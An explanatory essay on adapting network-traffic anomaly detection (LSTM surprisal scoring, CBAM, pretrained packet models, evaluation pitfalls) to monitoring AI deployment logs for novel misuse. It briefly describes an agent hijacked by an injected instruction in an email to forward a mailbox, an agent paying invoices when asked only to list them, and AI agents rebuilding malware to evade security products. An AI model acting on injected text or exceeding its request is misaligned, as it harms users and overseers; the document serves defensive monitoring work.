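# Using sequence-based anomaly detection from network traffic to find new misuse of AI systems

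## Network records, AI logs and two ways to detect misuse

Anomaly detection can find attacks on computers without a description of them. A defender builds a model of ordinary activity, called the baseline, and raises an alarm when new activity departs from it. Security researchers began applying the idea in the 1980s, first to records of what people did on shared machines and later to records of traffic between machines.

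Companies that run AI systems now hold large records of what customers asked for, what the system answered, and what it did with its tools. Some of that activity is misuse, including kinds nobody has yet described. Sequence-based anomaly detection, as used on network traffic, seems well suited to finding these new kinds, but whether it is depends a good deal on what network records and AI logs contain. This section therefore begins with an example of each.

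### A flow record

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of sender and receiver. Some defenders copy and inspect every packet. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that this is getting harder because fast networks carry too many packets to inspect or store, encryption hides their content, and reading everybody's harmless traffic invades privacy. Defenders can instead use flow records, which take less storage and processing because each one summarizes a communication between two computers in one line and leaves out the content.

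*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) is the internet standard for exporting such records. It defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses and ports, and the protocol. A record with invented values might look like this:

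| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 10:02:11 | when the first packet passed the monitor |
| Duration | 8.4 seconds | time from the first packet to the last |
| Source address | 10.0.4.17 | a computer in an office |
| Source port | 51544 | a number the computer picked for this connection |
| Destination address | 203.0.113.25 | a server outside the office |
| Destination port | 443 | the usual number for encrypted web traffic |
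| Protocol | TCP | the rules for exchanging the packets |
| Packets | 22 | how many packets went out |
| Bytes | 6,480 | their total size |

A record made with the five-field key covers only one direction, so the server's reply gets its own record. Rimmer and colleagues describe a usage in which one flow covers both directions.

This line shows an analyst that an office computer sent about six kilobytes to an outside server, but not whether somebody was booking a train or leaking a customer list. Flow records are still useful because many attacks produce recognizable traffic patterns. A crude attempt to overload a server can show in a single record, as a great many packets sent one way in a short time. Other attacks show only across several records. For example, hundreds of failed logins in a row probably mean that somebody is guessing passwords. A defender therefore has to choose a unit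 of aggregation, the group of events that the detector scores together, such as all traffic between two addresses in one hour.

### A trace from a deployment log

A deployment log records the requests made to an AI system, its outputs, its tool calls and their results, times, and account details. Tool calls matter most when the system works as an agent, meaning it carries out a task in steps and uses other software to do so, for instance to search a mailbox or run a program. A trace is the ordered record of one agent's work on one task.

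OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives a small example of logged content. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the input, the tool returns a short report, and the model uses the report to answer. The trace below follows the same order, but its values are invented and its user is a clerk in a firm's accounts department.

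| Event | Time | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | | organisation 381, account 20457, session 9912 |
| Request | 10:02:11 | asks for a list of the March invoices that are still unpaid |
| Tool call | 10:02:14 | mail search for "invoice March"; allowed by a standing permission |
| Tool result | 10:02:15 | success; three messages, 14,206 bytes |
| Output | 10:02:19 | a list of three invoices with amounts and due dates |

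The flow record covers these same eight seconds. A monitor at the edge of the clerk's office network would have stored one or two lines of addresses and byte counts, while the AI company could have stored the purpose of the whole exchange.

Many deployment logs hold less than the table shows. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents the events that the company's Cowork agent can export to a customer's own log store, lists fields much like those in the table: session, account and organisation, the name of each tool, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and an identifier linking each event to the prompt that triggered it. The text of the prompt and the inputs to the tools are left out unless an administrator turns them on. The listed fields include the size of a tool's result but not its content. OpenTelemetry also makes message content optional and warns that it is likely to include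 personal information. Without that content, a deployment log is much closer to a file of flow records than the table suggests.

The pieces of a trace may also be stored in different places. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list logging scattered across distributed infrastructure as one of the obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST that drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Somebody may have to assemble a trace before any detector can score it.

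### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches a description of known misuse. The open-source tool Snort, for example, compares packets with a list of patterns, such as a web request that contains the path of a Linux server's password file. In a deployment log, a similar rule might raise an alarm when a request repeats a published trick for getting around the AI system's restrictions. Another name for this method in some of the network literature is "misuse detection", which is unhelpful here because both methods are used to detect misuse.

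Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a learned model of ordinary activity. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes this strategy as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. Dorothy Denning set out the premise behind it in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She reasoned that someone who exploits a system has to use it abnormally, so misuse leaves unusual traces in the system's records.

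Defenders soon combined the two methods. NIDES, an early system from the research institute SRI, kept a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour to catch intruders using someone else's account, and also had rules for known types of intrusion. According to Rimmer and colleagues, commercial products still very rarely rely on anomaly detection alone.

Detection models also differ in how they learn. In supervised learning, the training examples are labelled as attacks or as harmless, while in unsupervised learning they are unlabelled. A supervised model can recognise variants of the attacks in its training data, so it works much like a list of signatures but matches less rigidly. However, it needs a fair number of labelled examples of every kind of attack, and these are expensive to produce. Anomaly detectors mostly don't need them. Rimmer and colleagues call a detector semi-supervised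 if it trains only on traffic known to be normal. In practice, this can be close to unsupervised learning, since nobody labels any attacks and the "normal" traffic may only be assumed to be clean.

Anomaly detection became attractive because it might catch new attacks. A signature can be written only after somebody has caught and studied an attack, and until then signature-based detection can miss it. A supervised classifier has the same weakness because it works in what Rimmer and colleagues call a closed world, where every type of attack that will ever arrive is already in the training data. An anomaly detector, in principle, needs no knowledge of attacks. Axelsson mentions that it could also help detect the abuse of legitimate privileges, which is hard to capture in rules because the user is allowed to take each step. However, harmless unusual behavior also sets off alarms, and a patient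 attacker may gradually train the system to accept the attack as normal.

Attackers can now also use AI to evade signature-based detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

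### What a log of misuse may contain

Novel misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a kind for which the defender has neither a description nor examples. The same misuse can therefore be novel to one defender and known to another. Each program the espionage group rebuilt was new to the makers of security products. But an AI company that has once seen an account keep asking for malware to be altered until no product flags it already knows that kind of misuse, and a signature or a trained classifier may well find the next case. Anomaly detection should be judged on the misuse that those methods miss.

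There are at least four kinds of those cases. The simplest is deliberate misuse by the account holder. Anthropic reports examples including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users and surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. An account opened for fraud may have no harmless history, so its misuse would not stand out from its past activity, and the baseline has to come from other people's accounts.

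When an intruder uses stolen credentials, the account already has a history of its owner's activity. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI API keys during their break-ins. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the AI service in its owner's name. The criminals used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity platform. NIDES was built to detect intruders who use a legitimate user's account, so one would expect the old methods to transfer best to this kind of case.

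An agent can also go wrong while the right person is using it. Suppose one of the three messages in the clerk's trace contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the agent has been hijacked by text it read while working, a technique usually called prompt injection. The account, key and request are all legitimate, and any departure from the normal sequence begins halfway through the trace, just after a tool result.

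An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. For example, a clerk might ask for a list of invoices and the agent might pay them. Paying invoices is routine in an accounts department, so the payment is wrong only in relation to the request. One field in the log may help detect this. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the exported events show whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had given a permission under which it started automatically. If the user asked only for a list, a payment that ran on a standing permission is worth reviewing. An approval doesn't prove that the user wanted the payment, since they may not have understood what the step would do.

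The last two cases are "misuse" only in a loose sense, but a company that checks its logs for harm will want to find them too. Cases can also overlap, as they did when the thieves used a stolen key for deliberate attacks. Each of the four would be exposed by a different comparison: with other accounts, with the account's own past, with the earlier part of the same trace, or with the request. A detector that works well on stolen keys may therefore be useless against an overreaching agent.

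### Counting the errors

Any detector of this kind scores each unit and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the defender picks. Suppose a company scores 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are misuse (these counts are also invented).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of misuse that raises an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless units that raise one, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 15 of 64, about 23%. Axelsson writes the three as conditional probabilities, which makes it harder to confuse them:

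- detection rate = P(alarm | misuse)
- false positive rate = P(alarm | harmless)
- precision = P(misuse | alarm)

Axelsson calls the third figure the Bayesian detection rate. It is the one that matters to an analyst in practice, because the analyst starts from the alarm. It depends on the base rate, the share of all units that are misuse, which is 2% in the table. If misuse were rarer, the same detector would have a lower Bayesian detection rate, as Axelsson calculated for computer intrusions.

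Research papers often report a fourth number, the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless unit. A value of 1 means that every attack outranks every harmless unit, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 1,000 sessions contain 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one misuse session and one harmless session. If the misuse session has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A detector with that AUC can still produce the results in the table above, where more than three alarms in four are false, so a high AUC does not show that acting on the alarms would be practical.

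### The assumptions behind the method

Rimmer and colleagues list the conditions that anomaly detection needs to work on a network. Normal traffic must fall within a region with well-defined boundaries, and the training data must contain no attacks. Attacks must be rare and differ enough from normal traffic, which is Denning's premise. Whatever deviates must also be malicious, which is a separate and stronger claim. Finally, the method must detect every type of attack about equally well. They add that the reliability of these assumptions varies from one environment to another.

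AI deployment logs are very different from network records. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on, one participant asked how to track agent behaviour that falls outside the expected distribution. They also raise the possibility that useful monitoring research from outside AI is going unnoticed. Network anomaly detection is a fair candidate, because its procedure does not obviously depend on networks. It involves turning each event into a symbol, learning which symbols tend to follow which, as Benjamin Radford and colleagues did with flow records, and raising an alarm at sequences to which the model assigns a low probability.

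Few studies have directly tested which parts of that procedure carry over to the logs of AI systems and which of its assumptions fail there. Much of the evidence comes from network traffic, and it applies to AI logs only to the extent that an agent's actions behave like connections between computers.

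## How a sequence model scores network traffic

A detector that flags improbable sequences has to measure how improbable each sequence is. Language models can do this because they estimate the probability of each word given the words before it. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Radford, Apolonio and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to flow records, treating each record as a word and the traffic between two computers as a text. Networked computers follow protocols, which resemble a grammar, and the researchers expected a model to learn that grammar from the records without being given its rules.

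### From flow records to tokens

A language model needs a limited vocabulary, but two flow records are rarely identical. Radford and colleagues therefore discarded most of each record and kept a token, a symbol that stands for one event. In one version, the token joined the protocol to the size of the flow on a logarithmic scale:

token = protocol : floor(log₂(bytes))

A TCP flow of 1,500 bytes becomes TCP:10, because log₂(1,500) is about 10.55, which is rounded down to 10. Every TCP flow between 1,024 and 2,047 bytes gets the same token. The clerk's 6,480-byte flow from the previous section would become TCP:12.

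In the other version, the researchers reduced each record to the lower of its two port numbers, which usually identifies the service, and merged all ports above 10,000 into one token. The clerk's record would become 443.

Tokens this coarse each appear often enough for the model to learn where they normally occur. But a train booking and a stolen customer list of about the same size both become TCP:12, and the model could distinguish them only by the surrounding flows. Choosing tokens therefore means guessing what an attack will change, which is harder for agent actions because they carry text as well as size.

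The tokens also need sorting, because neighbouring log lines on a busy network usually belong to unrelated conversations. Radford and colleagues grouped all flows between the same two addresses, in either direction, within one hour, and ordered them by time. A group might be TCP:10, TCP:12, UDP:04. Their data contained about 1.9 million flows in 168,218 groups, an average of roughly eleven per group.

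### Predicting the eleventh token

The model reads a window of ten tokens and predicts the eleventh. The window then moves forward by one token and the model predicts again, repeating this until the end of the group. The first tokens of a group have fewer than ten tokens before them, so blanks fill the rest of the window, and the model ignores these blanks.

Radford and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In a simple recurrent network, the influence of early tokens fades quickly. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with memory cells that follow an updating rule:

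new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

At every step, the network computes f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current token and its previous state. The value of f controls how much of its contents the cell keeps, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1, and i controls how much of the current token enters the cell. A third value controls how much the cell's contents affect the output. Training sets the weights used to compute all three values, so the network can learn, for example, to retain a trace of a large download while it reads the small flows that follow.

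In this model, a first layer turned each token into a list of 100 numbers. Two LSTM layers with 50 cells each then processed the window both forwards and backwards. Processing it backwards does not reveal the token to be predicted, because that token, the eleventh, lies outside the window. The last layer gave a probability to every token in the vocabulary. During training, the software adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

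The training is unsupervised. Radford and colleagues used the labels in their data only afterwards, to evaluate the scores.

### Surprisal

The score of a single token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal = −ln P(token | the ten tokens before it)

Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A token that the model predicted with certainty has a surprisal of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Radford and colleagues call surprisal logarithmic loss, and training minimises its average.

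An analyst wants to know about a whole conversation, so the detector has to combine the surprisals of a group of tokens. Suppose a group has ten tokens, and the model gave nine of them a probability of 0.5 and one a probability of 0.01. The mean surprisal is (9 × 0.693 + 4.605) / 10 = 1.08 nats, while the maximum is 4.61. The table compares this group with two other invented groups.

| Probabilities in the group | Mean surprisal | Maximum surprisal |
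|---|---|---|
| nine tokens at 0.5, one at 0.01 | 1.08 | 4.61 |
| ten tokens at 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| ninety-nine tokens at 0.5, one at 0.01 | 0.73 | 4.61 |

Ranking by the mean makes the group with ten tokens at 0.3 the most unusual, even though nothing in particular happened in it. In the longest group, there is so much ordinary traffic that the rare event barely affects the mean. Scoring by the maximum detects that event however much harmless traffic surrounds it.

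Radford and colleagues scored each group by its maximum score. This matched their labels, which counted a group as an attack if any of its flows was an attack, and it worked better than averaging in their tests. But a long harmless group has more chances to contain a rare token, which increases the number of false alarms.

### Results on a simulated week

Radford and colleagues tested the method on the ISCX dataset, which covers seven days of simulated traffic from June 2010. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), the dataset's makers recorded it on a small test network with 21 Windows workstations. The attacks include an infiltration, password guessing, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to overload it. The full packets take up about 90 gigabytes and the flow records only 412 megabytes.

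The best model reached an AUC of 0.84 using tokens made from protocol and size, which did better than those made from ports in every comparison. Floods produce so many flows that they could have dominated the result, but the AUC hardly changed when the researchers removed the two days that contained them.

One baseline model trained only on the first day and a half of traffic, which contained no attacks. Another trained on the whole week, attacks included, and did better with both kinds of token. This could help AI companies, which can hardly guarantee that any stretch of their logs is free of misuse.

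However, the two models' training data differed in more than whether they contained attacks. The model trained on the whole week had several times as much data, and Radford and colleagues suspect that this is why it performed better, since an LSTM has many weights to estimate. They planned to test this by training on a smaller sample of the week. The model was also trained on the same flows it scored. That would lower the surprisal of harmless traffic from later in the week, which was not in the other model's training data. The result shows that some attacks remain detectable when the training data contain them, but contamination may still make detection worse.

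The best AUC, 0.84, comes from a model trained on the same data it scored. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work in operation, where a detector must score traffic that arrives after training, and they recommend retraining periodically on past traffic. They offer no way to choose a threshold without labels, and they warn that a model with a high AUC may still raise too many false alarms for anyone to inspect.

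### Does the order of events help?

The LSTM is used to learn from the order of tokens. If rare tokens alone are enough to identify attacks, a defender could count how often each token occurs instead of using a neural network. Two months after the first paper, Radford, Richardson and Davis (2018) compared the LSTM with frequency counting in *Sequence Aggregation Rules for Anomaly Detection in Computer Network Traffic*.

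The researchers used CICIDS2017, a newer dataset with five days of traffic. Software imitated ordinary users, and people carried out the attacks by hand. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had about 2.9 million flows. They trained their models on the first day, which contained no attacks, and used them to score the other four.

They also tried five units of aggregation. The flows in each hour could share a source address, a destination address, both, an address inside the network or an address outside it. With two kinds of token and three training runs for each combination, this made 30 LSTMs. The rival was a single count for each kind of token:

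score = −(share of training tokens identical to this one)

The count estimates a token's overall probability, while the LSTM estimates its probability given the ten tokens before it, so any advantage of the LSTM should come from context. Both used the negative probability as the score instead of the negative log probability. This doesn't change the AUC for single tokens because the ranking stays the same.

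Radford, Richardson and Davis scored every flow separately instead of taking the maximum over groups, so their AUCs are not comparable with the earlier 0.84. The table gives the best of the five LSTM results in each case.

| Attack | Flows | LSTM, size tokens | Count, size tokens | LSTM, port tokens | Count, port tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Hulk (a flood of web requests) | 231,073 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
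| Port scan | 158,930 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Password guessing on a file server | 7,938 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The count did much better on all attacks combined. Hulk and the port scan make up about 83% of the attack flows, so they largely determine that result. A port scan tries one port after another to find out which services a computer offers. This produces many tokens that are rare in ordinary traffic, which a count is well suited to detecting.

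The LSTMs did better on infiltration, in which a victim runs malicious software, and on SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web request. With size tokens, they beat the count on both attacks under all five units of aggregation, although by only 0.01 in the closest case. Both attacks are also much closer than a flood to what a company would want a novelty detector to find. But the results are based on 36 and 21 flows, respectively.

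Radford, Richardson and Davis describe these as the only two exceptions. Their figures for size tokens show a few more, including password guessing and botnet traffic, where at least one LSTM beat the count. These cases are less convincing because they depend on choosing the best unit of aggregation after seeing the results, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

### Why the count may have won

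Radford, Richardson and Davis suggest that a token's frequency may matter more than its place in the sequence. The port scan supports this, but some of the count's other results are weaker than they look. With port tokens, the count scored exactly 0.71 on six different attacks, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and two slow-moving floods. Almost certainly, all six went to a web server on port 80, so their flows had the same token and the same score. The count could not have separated any of them from a harmless visit to a website on that port. Its 0.71 reflects how rare port 80 was compared with the rest of the simulated traffic. The researchers expect counting to be unsatisfactory on all but the most uniform networks.

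An LSTM may detect only the beginning of an attack. In a flood of 1,000 identical flows, the model might give the first a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.91 nats. After a few repetitions, it might give each further flow a probability of 0.9, or 0.11 nats. If every flow counts separately, nearly the whole attack then gets lower anomaly scores than normal traffic, and the AUC falls below 0.5.

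In several attacks, the LSTMs consistently predicted the attack flows better than the rest of the traffic. When the researchers grouped flows by source address, the LSTMs with size tokens had an AUC of 0.08 on cross-site scripting and 0.18 on password guessing against a website, both far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Taking the maximum score over a group would have kept the surprising first flow, which may be partly why the earlier study did better. Radford, Richardson and Davis left the direct test, relabeling repeated attack tokens, to later work.

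Another of their explanations is that flow records contain little sequential information, since a single record may summarise hundreds of packets. They compare this to replacing every sentence of a text with its word and letter counts. The results on infiltration and SQL injection suggest that some useful order survives, at least for certain attacks.

Another possible cause, which the paper does not discuss, is the weighting of tokens in training. Because some tokens are far more common than others, Radford, Richardson and Davis gave tokens different weights. The usual practice is to weight each token by the inverse of its frequency, so that mistakes on rare tokens add more to the loss. A model trained this way learns something proportional to P(token | context) / P(token) rather than P(token | context), so the token's overall rarity cancels out. If the researchers used such weights, they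 removed from the LSTM scores the information that the count relies on, and the comparison would understate what an LSTM can do with the same records.

None of this justifies using the LSTM as tested. A frequency count takes minutes to build and has no settings to tune, so anyone who wants to use a sequence model on AI logs should first test whether the model beats this simpler baseline.

### A model built for quieter attacks

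*CBAM* (Clausen, Grov and Aspinall, 2021) presents stronger evidence that the order of flows can help detect attacks. Its contextual bidirectional anomaly model is designed to detect attacks that give someone access to a computer. These attacks produce little traffic and often look unusual only when compared with the flows around them.

CBAM groups the traffic of one computer into sessions of at most 25 flows. A flow belongs to the current session if it starts less than eight seconds after the previous one. This limit is based on the data, where about 90% of flows started that soon after the one before. The model also receives more information about each flow than its predecessors did: one symbol for the combination of protocol, port and direction, another for one of seven size ranges, and a third for the type of computer.

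Like the earlier models, CBAM has two LSTM layers that read in both directions, but it predicts each flow from the flows before and after it, while Radford and colleagues used only the earlier ones. This helps especially at the start of a session, when there are few earlier flows to use. In sessions of fewer than five flows, reading in both directions cut the false positive rate from about 1.7% to about 0.1%. The detector can only give its final score once the session is over, but the wait is seldom long, since the average session lasted 5.6 seconds.

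To score a session, CBAM essentially averages the probabilities of its flows and subtracts the average from 1. The earlier group, with nine tokens at 0.5 and one at 0.01, has an average probability of 0.451, so its score would be 0.549, compared with 0.5 if all ten tokens had been at 0.5. A single rare event barely changes the score. Clausen and colleagues recognise this weakness and note that an attacker might hide among normal communications on the same computer.

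They set the threshold at the score that 99.9% of harmless training sessions stayed below, which requires no labelled attacks. CBAM's false positive rate was 0.16%. On CICIDS2017, it produced these results:

| Attack | Sessions | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 4 | 100% |
| Password guessing, file server | 243 | 91% |
| SQL injection | 8 | 75% |
| Password guessing, remote login | 210 | 74% |
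| Password guessing, website | 88 | 66% |
| Infiltration | 17 | 41% |
| Cross-site scripting | 41 | 0% |

Clausen and colleagues also examined individual sessions to find what had raised their scores. In one SQL injection, a web server exchanged ordinary requests with visitors and made its usual database queries, but two of the queries were orders of magnitude larger than the model predicted from the surrounding flows. In an infiltration, the computer looked up one internet address after another. A web connection normally follows a lookup, but this session had only one such connection. A model needs context to detect this kind of anomaly, because lookups are among the most common events on any network and would not stand out in a count of ports.

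The model from Clausen and colleagues also failed to detect cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page so that it runs in the visitor's browser. They introduce their method with an example of this attack from CICIDS2017, in which a few large web flows precede a long run of tiny ones, and call the pattern very unusual. But the model flagged none of the 41 sessions, and their median score of 0.20 was within the range for harmless traffic. A tiny flow between two other tiny flows is easy to predict, so the failure looks like the problem that Radford, Richardson and Davis suspected in their own LSTMs.

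Researchers also tested CBAM on real traffic from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where an authorised team had staged attacks. In two of the three attack periods, no session scored remarkably high, perhaps because the attackers' activity left no trace on the network. In the third, 20 sessions on two computers did. On one of the computers, each of these sessions consisted of a single flow to a Microsoft file-sharing service, after which the model had predicted at least one more flow. The laboratory recorded only the times of the attacks, so these sessions were probably part of the attack, but this is not certain.

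Among the simpler models tested on CICIDS2017, a Markov chain, which predicts each event only from the one before it, had a mean AUC of 0.53. A finite automaton, which can distinguish between some longer histories, reached 0.64, and a smaller LSTM reached 0.86. Longer memory seems to help, but the two simplest models also lacked the flow sizes that exposed the SQL injection. Clausen and colleagues did not test a frequency count, the method that outperformed the earlier LSTMs, so their results do not show whether CBAM would have beaten it.

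### Faults in the test data

Both comparisons used the original version of CICIDS2017, which later turned out to contain serious errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced many of them to CICFlowMeter, the program that had turned the packets into flow records. Normally, each side of a TCP connection sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished. Engelen and colleagues explain in the notes to their corrected version that CICFlowMeter closed the record after the first FIN, so the last packets of a connection could start a new record. A sequence model would then receive an extra token for an event that never happened.

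*Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists further problems, including miscalculated features, wrongly identified protocols and labeling mistakes. A wrong protocol makes the size token wrong, because the protocol is half of that token. Labeling mistakes make the evaluation less reliable, since a correct alarm may count as a false one. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the investigation to the dataset's 2018 successor.

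Cleaning the data can greatly change their composition. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from the corrected release and also removes exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. That leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with the 158,930 that Radford, Richardson and Davis had. Much of the reduction is probably because a scan repeats nearly the same flow thousands of times. The experiments leave out Heartbleed and infiltration, and infiltration was one of the two attacks on which the LSTMs had done best.

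The errors do not clearly favour one side. False extra records would disturb the order an LSTM depends on, but they could also add regular patterns that make traffic easier to predict. The difference between 0.46 and 0.80 is large, so the result may well point in the same direction on corrected data. The exact figures are not very reliable, especially for attacks with a few dozen flows.

### Models pretrained on packets

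Radford, Richardson and Davis recommended applying sequence models directly to packets, which retain more detail. Other researchers have since done this with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In a transformer, each position in the sequence can draw directly on all the others, whereas an LSTM passes information along step by step. Developers pretrain the transformer on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, typically by hiding some bytes and having the model fill them in. They then train it further on labelled examples for a particular task.

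Most of this work concerns classification rather than anomaly detection. For example, a model might work out which website somebody visited over an encrypted connection. The work is still relevant to whether a model can learn useful patterns from unlabelled traffic. Early reports gave accuracies of up to 98%.

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found that much of this came from a flaw in the tests. Many earlier studies had split the data by packet, so packets from one connection could appear in both the training and test sets. TCP numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar sequence numbers. A model could use these numbers to match a test packet to a connection in the training set and copy its label.

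The researchers showed this by testing how well ET-BERT, one of the best-known models, could tell 120 websites apart. It classified 97.4% of packets correctly when packets from the same connection could appear in both the training and test sets, but only 28.0% when each connection was kept within one set. When the researchers froze the pretrained part and trained only a small classifier on top of it, accuracy was 10.9%. They also repeated the flawed first test with random weights in place of the pretrained ones. Accuracy was still 97.1%, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing to the original 97.4%. A test on agent logs could leak in the same way if steps from one trace ended up in both sets.

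Simple methods again did well. Zhao and colleagues built a pretrained model that learned from packet headers and did much better than the other pretrained models. Its macro F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each website and then averages over the websites, was 63.7%. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 78.0% using header fields chosen by experts. Both scores depended heavily on IP addresses. Without them, the random forest scored 39.4% and the pretrained model 13.0%.

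*SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion by randomising the features that could serve as shortcuts. This lowered ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points to 59%, and that of a rival, YaTC, by 25 points to 68%.

*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined how four pretrained models, including these two, represent traffic. Each model turns a flow into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between randomly chosen flows was 0.86, so the models gave very different traffic almost the same representation. This would be a serious defect for anomaly detection, because an unusual flow has to end up far from the ordinary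 ones. The defect can be partly corrected, and doing so raised F1 scores by up to 0.35 without changing the models' design.

*Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later qualified this criticism by showing that deleting a feature only from the test data can exaggerate how much a model depends on it, because the model then gets inputs unlike any it trained on. Two pretrained models lost 11 to 13 points when the researchers blanked IP addresses in the test data alone, but recovered almost all of that loss when they blanked the addresses in training as well. This effect does not fully explain the leak of sequence numbers, because ET-BERT still reached only 52.2% when Zhao and colleagues removed the sequence numbers and timestamps from both the training and test data.

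In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined what a model can learn from encrypted traffic. They measured how much one byte helps to predict another. In the encrypted content, it barely helped, as expected of good encryption. In the parts that remain readable, such as the messages that set up the connection, neighbouring bytes were clearly related. Order mattered to their model only where there was structure to learn. Shuffling the content of the first packet cut the model's accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling the next four packets cut it by little more than one point.

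They also found that ET-BERT's tokens made its training exercise too easy. Each token covers two bytes and overlaps with the next, so the bytes a, b, c and d become ab, bc and cd. If bc is hidden during training, the model can still recover b and c from ab and cd. Using single bytes as tokens raised macro F1 from 60.0% to 86.2% on one of the website tasks, with the rest of the design unchanged. Their full model beat simpler classifiers by 6 to 31 points on four public tasks, without access to addresses or ports. Pretraining on traffic can therefore work, and the disappointing results of 2025 partly reflect poor token choices.

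*NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) applies a pretrained model to anomaly detection. It leaves the weights of netFound, a transformer trained on unlabelled traffic, unchanged and trains a second network on harmless flows only. The second network compresses netFound's representation of a flow and then rebuilds it. A large error marks the flow as unusual, because the network has learned to rebuild ordinary traffic and does badly on anything else. The error serves the same purpose as surprisal.

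The simple baseline here was an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data at random and treats flows that quickly end up alone as anomalies. On ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, NetVAD detected 96.2% of attack flows with a false positive rate of 5.0%. The isolation forest, which uses no pretrained network, detected 90.5% with a false positive rate of 5.9%. On IoT-23, a harder dataset, NetVAD detected 99.5% of the flows from a botnet called Okiru, while the isolation forest detected 0.2%. Pretraining was essential to NetVAD, unlike in the experiment with ET-BERT. When Fürst and colleagues trained the whole system from scratch, its macro F1 on ToN-IoT fell from 95.9% to 19.0%.

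NetVAD detected only 3.4% of the port scans in IoT-23. Each of those flows is a single packet, so simple that the model rebuilds it almost perfectly. Fürst and colleagues suggest the same reason for weaker results on floods, which are highly repetitive. LSTMs also had trouble with repetitive attacks, so the weakness is not limited to one type of neural network. A model that scores events by how hard they are to predict or rebuild will tend to overlook misuse made up of simple, regular steps, unless it also counts them.

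Fürst and colleagues trained NetVAD without attacks but used 2,000 labelled attack flows to help choose its threshold. A defender against novel misuse would not have labelled examples of that misuse. Fürst and colleagues mention that one could instead derive the threshold from the scores of harmless traffic, as Clausen and colleagues did for CBAM, but report no results for that option.

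## Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

Surprisal measures how unusual an event is, but a defender wants to know whether it is harmful. To get from one to the other, the defender has to accept five premises:

1. Misuse differs from normal use.
2. The difference shows in the features that the defender records.
3. The model of normal use is good enough to reveal it.
4. Harmless oddities are few enough for people to check.
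5. Somebody can tell what an alarm means.

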